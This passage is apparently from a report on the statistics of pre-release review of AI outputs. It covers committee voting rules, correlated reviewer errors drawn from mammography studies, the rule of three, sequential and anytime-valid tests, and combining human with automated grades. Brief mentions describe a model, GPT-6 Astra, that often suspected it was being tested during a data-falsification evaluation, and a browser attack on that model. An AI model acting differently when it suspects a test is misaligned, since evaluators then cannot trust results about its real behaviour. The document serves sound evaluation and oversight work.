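Sah and Stiglitz compare both designs with a committee, whose members all judge at once and which accepts a project if enough of them approve. Their condition for the best number of approvals amounts to weighing the votes. With the error rates above, a sound output is 0.95 / 0.30 = 3.17 times as likely as a faulty one to get a reviewer's approval, and 0.05 / 0.70 = 0.071 times as likely to get a flag. The committee should pass an output if

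3.17^approvals × 0.071^flags ≥ (0.02 / 0.98) × (cost of a missed fault / cost of a false alarm)

For one approval and one flag, the left side is 0.226, which gives the threshold of 11 again. With three reviewers, holding an output on a single flag is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs at least 35 times as much as a false alarm. If the ratio is between 0.8 and 35, a majority rule is better. A developer that adds a third reviewer but keeps the "anyone" rule can therefore end up worse off, even if the third reviewer is unpaid. Sah and Stiglitz show more generally that the number of approvals required should grow more slowly than the size of the committee.

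They also find that a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, gains on a hierarchy, where every reviewer must approve, as the projects improve. If 0.2% of outputs had faults instead of 2%, a missed fault would have to be 113 times as bad as a false alarm for it to be better to act on a flag from either of two reviewers than to require both. Severe faults in AI outputs can easily be that bad, but faults of tone or formatting rarely are, so one review may need different rules for different faults.

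Sah and Stiglitz add a delay cost proportional to the number of successive evaluations an accepted project goes through. This cost is lowest for a committee and highest for a hierarchy. If the insurer that checks an agent's letters used sequential review, every letter that goes out would wait for two people under an "anyone" rule, while 94% of letters would leave after one check under an "all" rule.

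Majority voting and arbitration lie between a hierarchy and a polyarchy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites work by Christensen and Knudsen on such intermediate designs, which can achieve trade-offs that neither extreme can but require consulting more people.

### The price of one more caught fault

Suppose reading an output takes three minutes and clearing a false alarm takes ten. For 1,000 outputs, the first review takes about 58 hours and catches 14 faults, or four hours per fault. Under the "anyone" rule, a second independent reviewer adds 47 hours of reading and eight hours of clearing false alarms, and catches 4.2 more faults, or 13 hours per fault. If each missed fault wastes ten hours, as in Lijo's example, the first round saves more time than it takes, but the second doesn't.

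Giving the first reviewer twice as long would have the same effect as adding a second reviewer, according to the exponential formula for search time. A reviewer who catches 70% of faults in three minutes would catch 91% in six. A second person is therefore most valuable for faults that the first reviewer wouldn't recognise however long they looked.

The gain shrinks once reviewers share blind spots. Suppose 20% of faults are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer catches 87.5% of the others, which still gives a catch rate of 70%. After two rounds the share of faults missed is

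0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² = 21%

After three rounds it is 20%, and no further round can lower it.

| Round | Extra faults caught if mistakes are independent | Hours per fault | Extra faults caught if 20% are invisible | Hours per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Second | 4.2 | 13 | 1.75 | 31 |
| Third | 1.3 | 41 | 0.2 | 237 |

Shared blind spots also change the best rule for combining verdicts. They make two reviewers disagree less often about faulty outputs, so an output they disagree about is less likely to be faulty. Rejecting an output if either reviewer flags it ("anyone") therefore beats requiring both to flag it ("all") only if a missed fault is at least 27 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 11 times without shared blind spots. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies the same effect, starting from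 Sah and Stiglitz's screening problem.

### How often reviewers miss the same faults

The best evidence on repeated human review comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two people read every mammogram. In 99,013 screens, each read independently by two radiologists, the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. Because the programme called a woman back for tests if either reader wanted to, the second reader also added 530 false alarms. Each extra cancer found took about 1,200 more readings and led to tests for six or seven healthy women.

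Arbitration seems to reduce false alarms. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covered 28,636 women. The readers disagreed on 5.6% of cases and settled them by consensus or arbitration. Double reading found 148 cancers instead of 137, with 44 more women called back and 119 more asked to return early for another screen. Eleven extra cancers is a small number, and the women and readers differed from those in the larger study.

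*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed to test whether two readers' mistakes are independent. It used English screens in which neither reader could see the other's verdict. Of 6,856 women who turned out to have breast cancer, the first reader did not call back 3,343. The second reader called back more than half of all the women with cancer, and would also have called back more than half of those 3,343 if the readers' mistakes had been independent. The second reader called back only 418 of them, or 12.5%.

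The counts include cancers that doctors found only at the next screen, about three years later. Some of those were probably not yet visible at the earlier screen, like the invisible faults in the example above. Pre-release reviews face such faults too, such as misconduct that a model shows only in situations no tester thought to create.

Shared misses also distort a common method of estimating how many faults two reviewers overlooked, making the estimate too low. At women's first screens, one reader caught 738 cancers and the other 767, with 687 in common, so the second reader caught 93% of the cancers that the first had caught. If the second reader had caught 93% of all cancers, the total would have been 824, but it was 1,279. A developer that uses the overlap between two reviewers to estimate its missed faults could underestimate them in the same way.

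A formula from survey statistics turns the correlation between reviewers into a number of independent votes. If k reviewers have an average correlation φ between their errors, their votes are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent ones. The correlation between the two mammogram readers' misses was about 0.8, so for catching cancers, two readers were worth 1.1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

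The formula's value can never exceed 1 / φ, so adding more reviewers soon stops helping. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 models were worth only about two votes by this measure. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations between 0.49 and 0.71 among AI judges, and the gains from adding judges tailed off at about three.

Kohli estimated that labels from ten people on the same items would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models' labels were worth. The estimate treats people as interchangeable and comes from language puzzles, so it may not carry over to release reviews. The mammogram readers, who had similar training and looked at the same images, were far less independent than the people in Kohli's estimate.

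Developers also combine protections such as training, filters and monitoring, hoping that one will stop what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several imperfect layers reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion, but this holds only if the layers fail independently. The same condition applies to the four layers of the White House Accord, where an auditor or board committee that relies on the developer's own test results may miss the same problems the developer missed.

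### Seeing an earlier verdict

A second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's decision tends to move towards it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million English screens. In about two thirds of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman at her first screen, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader didn't want to call the woman back, seeing the decision made no difference.

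When both readers agreed to call a woman back, the case usually skipped arbitration, so more women were sent for tests where second readers could see the first reader's verdict (4.16%) than where they worked blind (3.96%). A smaller share of the women called back had cancer (20.6% compared with 22.1%), and the number of cancers found was about the same. Some of the gap may come from differences between screening centres, because first readers, who had no earlier verdict to see, also called back fewer women at centres where second readers worked blind. The pattern was similar at six centres that used both methods.

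The harm may be larger without arbitration. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which double reading caught 83% of cancers when the second reader worked blind and 76% otherwise. But blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless lumps.

A first reviewer's verdict has more influence on the second reviewer when the first is more senior. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that, in 83,265 Scottish screens, second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but pairs who agreed less sent more cases to the arbiter. A developer whose reviewers can see each other's verdicts might therefore have the junior reviewer go first.

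Hospital nurses often check each other's medicine doses before giving them to patients. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reviews an observational study in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse had already influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. An organisation that recorded only whether a second check took place would have rated this practice highly.

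In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) found that people reviewing short AI-generated video advertisements marked more mistakes when they could see an AI checker's findings. With the findings on screen, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, for mistakes such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. Two people who reviewed the same advertisements without the findings marked 26%. One of the two had reviewed the advertisements both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without.

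The extra marks could be real faults people overlooked or false alarms they copied. Reviewers accepted 75% of the checker's findings about products, while only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes, which may have contained fewer faults. Nobody had labelled the reviewed scenes independently, so Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how much of the agreement was misplaced trust. Rushing doesn't explain the difference, because people who worked without the findings but took at least as long still marked only 35% of scenes.

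The second reviewer can get most of the benefit of earlier findings without losing independence by recording a verdict first, then reading the findings and deciding whether to change the verdict. The review of nurses' checks recommends much the same procedure for checking medicines.

Independence is harder to protect under a sequential "all" rule, because the second reviewer receives only flagged outputs and knows it. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged outputs would keep the second reviewer from knowing which ones were flagged. In the example of 1,000 outputs, this adds only 63 readings, and it may catch some faults that the first reviewer missed.

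### Choosing a different reviewer

When reviewers share blind spots, a weaker reviewer with different blind spots can add more than another good reviewer of the same kind. In the example where 20% of faults are invisible to reviewers of one kind, a second reviewer of that kind cuts the share of faults missed from 30% to 21%. A reviewer whose mistakes were independent of the first one's would need to catch only 29% of faults to do the same, and one who caught 50% would cut the share missed to 15%.

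Specialist skill can help in the same way. In a Dutch comparison of eight radiologists, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. A developer with money for one more round of review for biological risks would probably gain more from a virologist than from another generalist.

Asking the same reviewer again may add no useful information. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI, tested whether follow-up judgements could tell correct first choices from incorrect ones. The first follow-up was somewhat informative, but the second pointed the wrong way, and the fitted model gave it no weight. The test included only 18 incorrect choices, so it is weak evidence about repetition in general.

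Models from different companies can still make similar mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies. Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of small panels by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by replacing one or two of the most accurate models, which made similar mistakes, with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. Ghanem warns of the same problem in software security, where one model might write the code, defend it and test it. A flaw that the model can't recognise would then pass all three stages.

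Changing the method can matter as much as changing the reviewer. Human experts noticed the flawed test copy in GPT-6 Astra's browser attack, which repeating an automated check would not have exposed. In the study of video advertisements, people marked a problem with the script in 88 reviews, and the AI checker had passed the script in 60 of them.

Developers can measure how much two reviewers' mistakes overlap by giving both the same planted faults. Suppose each misses 30 out of 100. If about nine of those are the same faults, their mistakes are close to independent, and a second round is worth much more than if they had 21 in common. The faults that both miss also show what kind of expertise the next reviewer needs.

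## How many outputs must be checked, and by how many people?

If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no faults, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all outputs are faulty. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no faults found, or about 4,300 if the reviewers catch only 70% of faults. When the total number of readings is fixed, a developer usually measures the fault rate best by assigning one reader to each output. Early stopping and automated grades can reduce the reading, but they help least when faults are rare.

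### The rule of three

If a share p of all outputs is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the fault rate were higher than 3/n, a sample of n would be clean less than one time in twenty. This is the rule of three, which doctors have long used. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the risk of a complication is below 3%.

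*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to eight widely used sets of AI safety tests. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result on any of them cannot show that a model gives harmful answers less than 0.1% of the time. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a model that gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries would get a clean result 59% of the time.

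Reviewers who miss faults make a clean sample weaker evidence. If they catch a share c of faults, they flag a real fault in only c × p of the outputs, so the limit becomes

3 / (c × n)

If reviewers catch 70% of faults, the developer needs to check about 4,300 outputs instead of 3,000, which takes 430 hours instead of 300 at six minutes each. The catch rate is an estimate, and if it is really 52%, the low end of the range in the earlier example with 30 planted faults, the developer would need to check about 5,800 outputs.

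A sample with no flags is unlikely, because reviewers also flag sound outputs. With a false alarm rate of 5%, they would wrongly flag about 215 of 4,300 outputs, and someone would have to check each flag. The sample is clean only if every flag turns out to be false.

If reviewers do find faults, the developer can still set a limit, but it needs a larger sample:

| Confirmed faults | Outputs for "under 1%" | Outputs for "under 0.1%" | Outputs for "under 0.1%" with a 70% catch rate |
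|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 6,800 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 | 11,100 |

A developer that requires a sample with no faults will also reject good models. If the fault rate is 0.063%, the rate OpenAI's monitor flagged for GPT-6 Astra, a random sample of 3,000 outputs would contain no faults only about 15% of the time, even though the rate is below 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of showing that this rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would need to read about 40,000 outputs, which would take 4,000 hours, so measurements this precise need automated grading.

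### What a clean sample assumes

The rule of three applies only to outputs like those in the sample. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Unless there is reason to think the tests predict real use, a clean result sets no limit on the fault rate among users. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show whether the tests resemble real attacks.

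Apollo's data-falsification test of GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts its rate below 0.015% for the prompts used. But in other runs Astra often suspected a test, and a model that does so could produce false labels much more often in real use.

The rule also assumes that each output is a separate piece of evidence. Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of outputs by

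1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of variants per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 outputs count as only about 880, which supports "under 0.34%". Kaur's example of unclear counting is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of them were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

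Attackers break the rule in a different way, because they search for the worst case while a fault rate is an average. They can also retry the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeatedly gave the same prompts to a small Google model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it. The model gave unsafe answers about 5.5% of the time even at the setting that should make its answers most repeatable. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

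Kaur therefore counts a red teamer's whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each attempt builds on the last. How much evidence a campaign provides when it fails to break the model depends on how often the same team would break a model known to be unsafe, and how often it would break an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a fault rate of one in 1,000. If they are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than those 4,400 prompts, because the team breaks acceptable models almost as often as unsafe ones. Developers almost never publish these rates.

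### More outputs or more reviewers

A developer with a budget of 3,000 readings could have one person read each of 3,000 outputs or three people read each of 1,000. For an estimate of the average rate, the variance, which measures how far the estimate would typically stray from the truth, is

σₒ² / N + σₑ² / (N × K)

Here N is the number of outputs and K is the number of reviewers per output. The first variance, σₒ², measures how much outputs differ from one another, and σₑ² measures how much reviewers differ over the same output. If the budget B fixes the number of readings, so that N × K = B, the formula becomes

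(K × σₒ² + σₑ²) / B

For a fixed number of reads, the standard error (typical miss) of the estimated rate of bad outputs grows with the number of reviewers per output, so one reviewer per output is best. The advantage can be small. For example, if 2% of outputs are bad, and reviewers catch 70% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, the standard error after correcting for these reviewer errors is 0.68 percentage points with 3,000 outputs read once and 0.77 with 1,000 outputs read three times.

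More reviewers per output make sense when outputs are expensive to produce. If producing an output costs a times as much as one reading, the best number of reviewers is

K = √(a × σₑ² / σₒ²)

In the example, the formula gives two or three reviewers per output when an output costs as much as one reading, and five when it costs four times as much, as an agent's long task may well do. The formula assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If they share blind spots, each extra reviewer adds less, so the best number would be lower.

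Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied the same choice for people who label data to train models. If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3 × p² × (1 − p)

If each person is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is already right 97% of the time, so increasing the group to 11 adds little. If each is right less than half the time, adding labellers makes the majority less accurate. A majority can also be less accurate than the best person in the group. For example, if three people are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the developer would do better to rely on the best one.

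Later evidence also supports spreading readings across items when the aim is to cover many of them. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used data on emotions to test how well a few people's labels predict those of a larger panel. A second extra label on the same item improved the forecast about a third as much as the first. In simulations, spreading labels across items beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14.

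Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated comparisons between two models using five sets of human labels on topics such as toxicity, offensiveness and the safety of conversations. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to show reliably which model was better on at least one measure, but this almost always took more than ten people per item. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the best split between items and raters depends on the measure. Adding items helps more when the aim is to match the majority's verdict, but capturing the range of opinion requires more raters.

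The results are compatible because reviewers can disagree for two reasons. If they disagree about whether a spreadsheet adds up, someone has made a mistake, but if they disagree about whether a joke is offensive, both may be reporting their own reactions correctly, and a majority vote would discard that information. Suppose that each of one model's outputs offends 10% of people, while another model offends everybody with 10% of its outputs and nobody with the rest. With one randomly chosen reader per output, both models would have the same average. A developer would need several readers per output to tell them apart, and would probably treat the two models differently.

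Several raters are also needed when the score of each individual output matters. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of language models' drawing, aims for a reliability of 0.75. It calculates the number of raters per drawing as 3 × (1 − ρ) / ρ, rounded up, where ρ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing. An earlier dataset of drawings had a correlation of 0.39, which calls for five raters, but *PainterBench* used 12, the number for a correlation of about 0.2.

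Both variance formulas leave out the error that comes from the choice of reviewers. If the few people reading the outputs happen to be strict, having them read more won't correct the bias. With R reviewers, the variance has an extra term, σᵣ² / R, where σᵣ² is the variance in strictness between reviewers. If the fault rates they report typically differ from the average by two percentage points, three reviewers leave an error of about 1.2 points, however much they read.

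In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring how labels are grouped. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of labels needed to tell two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The worse model had random changes to 30% of its responses, so telling apart two real models with a smaller gap would take even more labels.

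In Koomullil's *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three people read 651 descriptions of grants to US universities and decided which were for research. All three agreed on only 77% of them. The estimated total for research shifted by $3.93 billion depending on whose decisions Koomullil used, which was 2.7 times the sampling interval (the uncertainty from reading only a sample). A developer that reports a fault rate from two or three reviewers could also be overconfident if it ignores disagreement between them. It can check by having all of them read some of the same outputs.

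### Stopping early

Reviewers can stop early if the result is already clear, but only under a rule set in advance. Suppose a team reads 3,000 outputs, finds one fault, and extends the sample to 4,700 because the table allows one fault at that size. If it finds another, it extends to 6,300, and then to 7,800. Each step looks valid on its own, but if the true fault rate is 0.1%, the team has about an 11% chance of wrongly declaring it lower at some point, because each extension gives it another chance to pass by luck. That is more than twice the 5% it reports.

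The team can instead plan for an extension. It stops if the first 3,700 outputs are clean, and otherwise reads up to 5,600 and accepts a single fault. The chance of a false assurance is then about 4%, but a clean sample takes 700 more readings.

Researchers running drug trials test the results repeatedly so that they can stop as soon as a treatment clearly works or does harm. If they test five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. A group-sequential design fixes the number of tests in advance and makes each one stricter. The version that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977 uses a level of about 1.6% for each of five tests, which keeps the overall chance at 5%. This design suits a release review in which reviewers work in daily batches.

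Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, lets a developer decide after each output whether to pass the model, reject it or keep checking. The developer chooses an acceptable fault rate, say 0.1%, and an unacceptable one, say 1%. It then tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. Each clean output divides this ratio by about 1.009, and each fault multiplies it by 10. If the developer accepts about a 5% chance of rejecting an acceptable model and about a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable one, it rejects the model when the ratio reaches 19 and passes it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

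In Wald's sequential test, a model passes after 326 outputs if reviewers find no faults, and each fault they find adds about 255 outputs. Two faults in the first 185 outputs are enough to reject a model. The test needs about 400 outputs on average if the model's fault rate is 0.1% and about 240 if it is 1%, while a fixed-size test with similar error rates would take about 630. The saving is larger for the model with the 1% rate, and the earlier result gives its developer more days to fix it.

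*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten model evaluations, notes that these savings vary with difficulty, and a model whose rate lies between the two chosen rates can take longest. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point can differ from one run to the next, which makes results harder to reproduce, and that someone has to define an acceptable gap in performance beforehand.

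Anytime-valid methods let the developer look as often as it likes without setting a schedule. One way to understand them is as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the fault rate is below a limit u. After each output, the gambler's money multiplies by

1 + b × (u − x)

where x is 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a sound one, and b is the size of the bet. If the true rate is u or higher, the game never favours the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. A gambler who does reach $20 therefore has good evidence that the rate is below u. The size of the bet determines how the test treats faults:

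| Bet size b | Clean outputs for "under 0.1%" | Extra outputs after each fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 0.8 | 3,700 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 1,400 |

The largest bet requires the same number of clean outputs as the rule of three, but the gambler loses almost all their money at the first fault. Smaller bets require more clean outputs but recover sooner after a fault. The developer has to choose the bet size before seeing the results, or average over several sizes.

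Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use this method to put an upper limit on the chance that the next output shows a *new* kind of failure. A developer can fix or plan for the failures it has seen, so it may care more about the ones it hasn't. Their version averages over bet sizes and starting points, because a bet that starts while new failures are still common loses money early. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 types. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%.

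Bayesian methods, which update a prior belief as results arrive, justify repeated looks differently. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that the updated belief depends on the data and the prior, whatever the reason for stopping. The method still needs items in random order and a model that doesn't change during the test, so a new checkpoint halfway through would undermine it. It also doesn't guarantee a 5% limit on false assurances, which a developer with a release threshold may want.

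### Combining human and automated grades

An automated grader can score far more outputs than people can read, but its average may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human verdicts to measure the error and remove it. In words, the estimate is the grader's average over many outputs, plus the average difference between people and the grader on the outputs that both have judged. In symbols, it is

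(λ / N) × Σ fⱼ + (1 / n) × Σ (yᵢ − λ × fᵢ)

The first sum covers N outputs that only the grader has scored, and the second covers n outputs that people have also judged. The grader's score is f, the human verdict is y, and λ sets how much weight the grader's scores get. With λ = 0, the estimate is just the average human verdict.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. Both sets of outputs are random samples from the same source, so the grader's expected average score is the same for each, and the two terms that contain it cancel on average.

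Suppose a grader flags 6.0% of 10,000 outputs. People read another 500 and find 20 faulty, or 4.0%. The grader flagged 32 of those 500, or 6.4%, and was right about 18. With full weight on the grader, the estimated fault rate is 6.0 + (4.0 − 6.4) = 3.6%. Its standard error is 0.83 percentage points, only slightly better than the 0.88 from the human verdicts alone, because the grader raises so many false alarms. At the best weight, about 0.53, the estimate is 3.8% and the standard error drops to 0.64. Without the grader, people would have to read about 930 outputs to get the same standard error.

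Reported savings vary. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined 30 human labels with a language model's judgements of search results and cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, roughly what 48 human labels would have achieved alone. In a live system at Amazon, 100 labels and two hours of expert time were enough to pick the best of three versions, and a test on customers confirmed the choice. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that a grader that is wrong too often generally saves nothing. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), for example, GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots.

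Li and colleagues also combined automated and audited grades in their search for new kinds of failure. This cut the audited labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. By these figures, the method saves money if running and automatically grading a session costs less than about 36% of what a human reading costs. A language model stood in for the human auditors in the experiment, so the figures don't measure reviewers' time.

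A simpler method may capture most of the gain. The developer sorts outputs into groups by automated score, has people read a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human verdicts:

Σ (Nₕ / N) × ȳₕ

where Nₕ is the size of group h and ȳₕ is the average human verdict in its sample. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that once they had made ten such groups, further correction of the prediction-powered kind reduced the squared error by only 1 to 5%. A method that first learned from a paid pilot how many labels each group needed did better for 17 of 19 question-answering systems. But its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time, and on preference data it did better in just one of eight set-ups.

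Active inference goes further and gives people more of the outputs on which the grader is likely to be wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, each human correction gets a weight equal to one divided by the chance that a person would read that output:

(1 / N) × Σ [fᵢ + (rᵢ / πᵢ) × (yᵢ − fᵢ)]

Here πᵢ is the chance that a person reads output i, and rᵢ is 1 if a person read it and 0 otherwise. An output with a 10% chance of being read represents ten like it. One with a 0.1% chance would represent a thousand, so a single unexpected result could change the estimate greatly. The developer should therefore set a minimum chance for every output.

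Koomullil tested this approach on the grant descriptions. With 100 human labels, including those used to calibrate the predictions, it cut the error by 42% compared with a sample drawn in proportion to the dollars involved. The simpler sample would need about three times as many labels to match that. Strong restrictions on the calibration removed nearly all of the gain, and with uncalibrated predictions active sampling was worse than the simpler sample. The comparison did not count the time that three readers spent agreeing on each label.

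The rule of three still applies to all of these methods when faults are rare. If people read 500 outputs that the grader passed and find no faults, up to 0.6% of the passed outputs could still be faulty. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 passed outputs is faulty, people must read 3,000 of them without finding a fault, or 4,300 if they catch only 70% of faults. Choosing outputs that look suspicious finds more faults, but it doesn't remove this requirement.

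### Splitting the budget between kinds of label

Reviewers can also give cheaper judgements than full labels, such as which of two answers is better. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a budget between the two. If a comparison costs 1 unit and a full label costs 5, a budget of 1,000 units could buy 200 full labels, or 100 full labels and 500 comparisons. The best mixture depends on how much information each comparison provides for its cost, and estimating that requires a pilot with some full labels.

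The choice of automated graders can also depend on the budget. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines several sources that differ in cost and accuracy, and its best allocation shifts from cheap graders to more expensive, accurate ones as the budget grows.

Some full labels are always necessary. Dong and colleagues show that without them the estimate may not approach the true value, however many comparisons people make. A reviewer can say which of two answers is better even when both are faulty, so a developer can't learn from comparisons alone how often its model fails.

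## Which outputs should people look at?

When reviewers can read only some of the outputs, they catch more faults by choosing those where review would help most than by choosing at random. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, using an AI risk score to choose between one reader and two was associated with 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers found. But every ranking scores some faulty outputs as clean, so nobody reads them. Reviewers usually address this by reserving some reviews for randomly chosen outputs, though they then miss a few faults that the ranking would have found.

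### A budget and a score

Suppose a team has N outputs and time to review B of them. A program scores each output, and people read the first B outputs in the resulting ranking.

Random sampling needs no score and, on average, reaches a share B / N of the faults, where B is the number of outputs reviewed and N is the total. If reviewers read 200 of 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are faulty, they will see about four faulty ones and, with a catch rate of 70%, flag about three. If they instead used a score that put 60% of the faults among those 200 outputs, they would see 12 and flag about eight.

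The random sample is still better for estimating the overall fault rate, because it represents all the outputs. In the example, 6% of the outputs that the score selects are faulty, compared with 2% of all outputs. A firm that checks an agent's work before it goes out mainly wants to stop faults, so it gains most from a score. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to look at suspicious outputs to learn what kinds of faults exist, and at a random sample to estimate how common they are.

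The simplest approach is to rank outputs by the model's own confidence and read the least confident first. The confidence figures don't have to be accurate, as long as wrong answers tend to get lower figures than right ones. For example, the ranking can still work if answers given 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time.

### Accept, review or reject

Some outputs are so likely to be faulty that reading them wastes time. Muric and Minton (2026) therefore use two thresholds in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. A program accepts cases beyond one threshold, rejects cases beyond the other, and sends those in between to human reviewers. Muric and Minton assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that the program's probabilities are accurate, meaning that, for example, 95% of the cases it scores at 0.95 are positive.

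A program may estimate that an output has probability p of being faulty. If passing a faulty output is as bad as rejecting a good one, the program's best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). A perfect review removes that chance of error, which is largest at p = 0.5, so a limited review budget should go to the outputs closest to 50%.

The best band moves when the mistakes have different costs. Suppose the insurer's claims handler checks a letter in three minutes and writes one in ten, and a faulty letter that reaches a customer costs ten hours. For a draft with probability p of being faulty, the handler has three choices:

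| Choice | Expected minutes |
|---|---|
| Send it unread | 600 × p |
| Read it, and rewrite it if it is faulty | 3 + 10 × p |
| Rewrite it without reading | 10 |

Reading is the cheapest choice when p is between about 0.5% and 70%. The range starts so low because a missed fault costs much more than a check.

Muric and Minton choose thresholds to maximise the number of positive cases that the system identifies, but this objective needs correcting before anyone uses it. They report that the upper threshold barely affected this number in simulations of 10,000 cases. By their formula, the threshold can't affect the number at all, because a positive case counts whether a person or the program accepts it. A program that labelled everything positive would get the maximum score with no review. Counting all correct decisions or weighting mistakes by cost, which they mention as an alternative, avoids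 the problem.

### Ranking by the benefit of a review

A review is useful only if the output is faulty and the reviewer can do something about it. The expected benefit per minute is

chance of a fault × chance the reviewer fixes it × harm / minutes needed

Reviewing an output with a 90% chance of being faulty can be less useful than reviewing one with a 50% chance, if reviewers are less likely to fix the first one's fault. If they would fix the first fault 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time, and harm and reading time are equal, reviewing the second output prevents five times as much expected harm (0.45 against 0.09). When reading times differ, outputs can be ranked by expected harm prevented per minute of reading. This shortcut may leave a little time unused at the end, but the loss is small if each reading takes a small part of the total time available.

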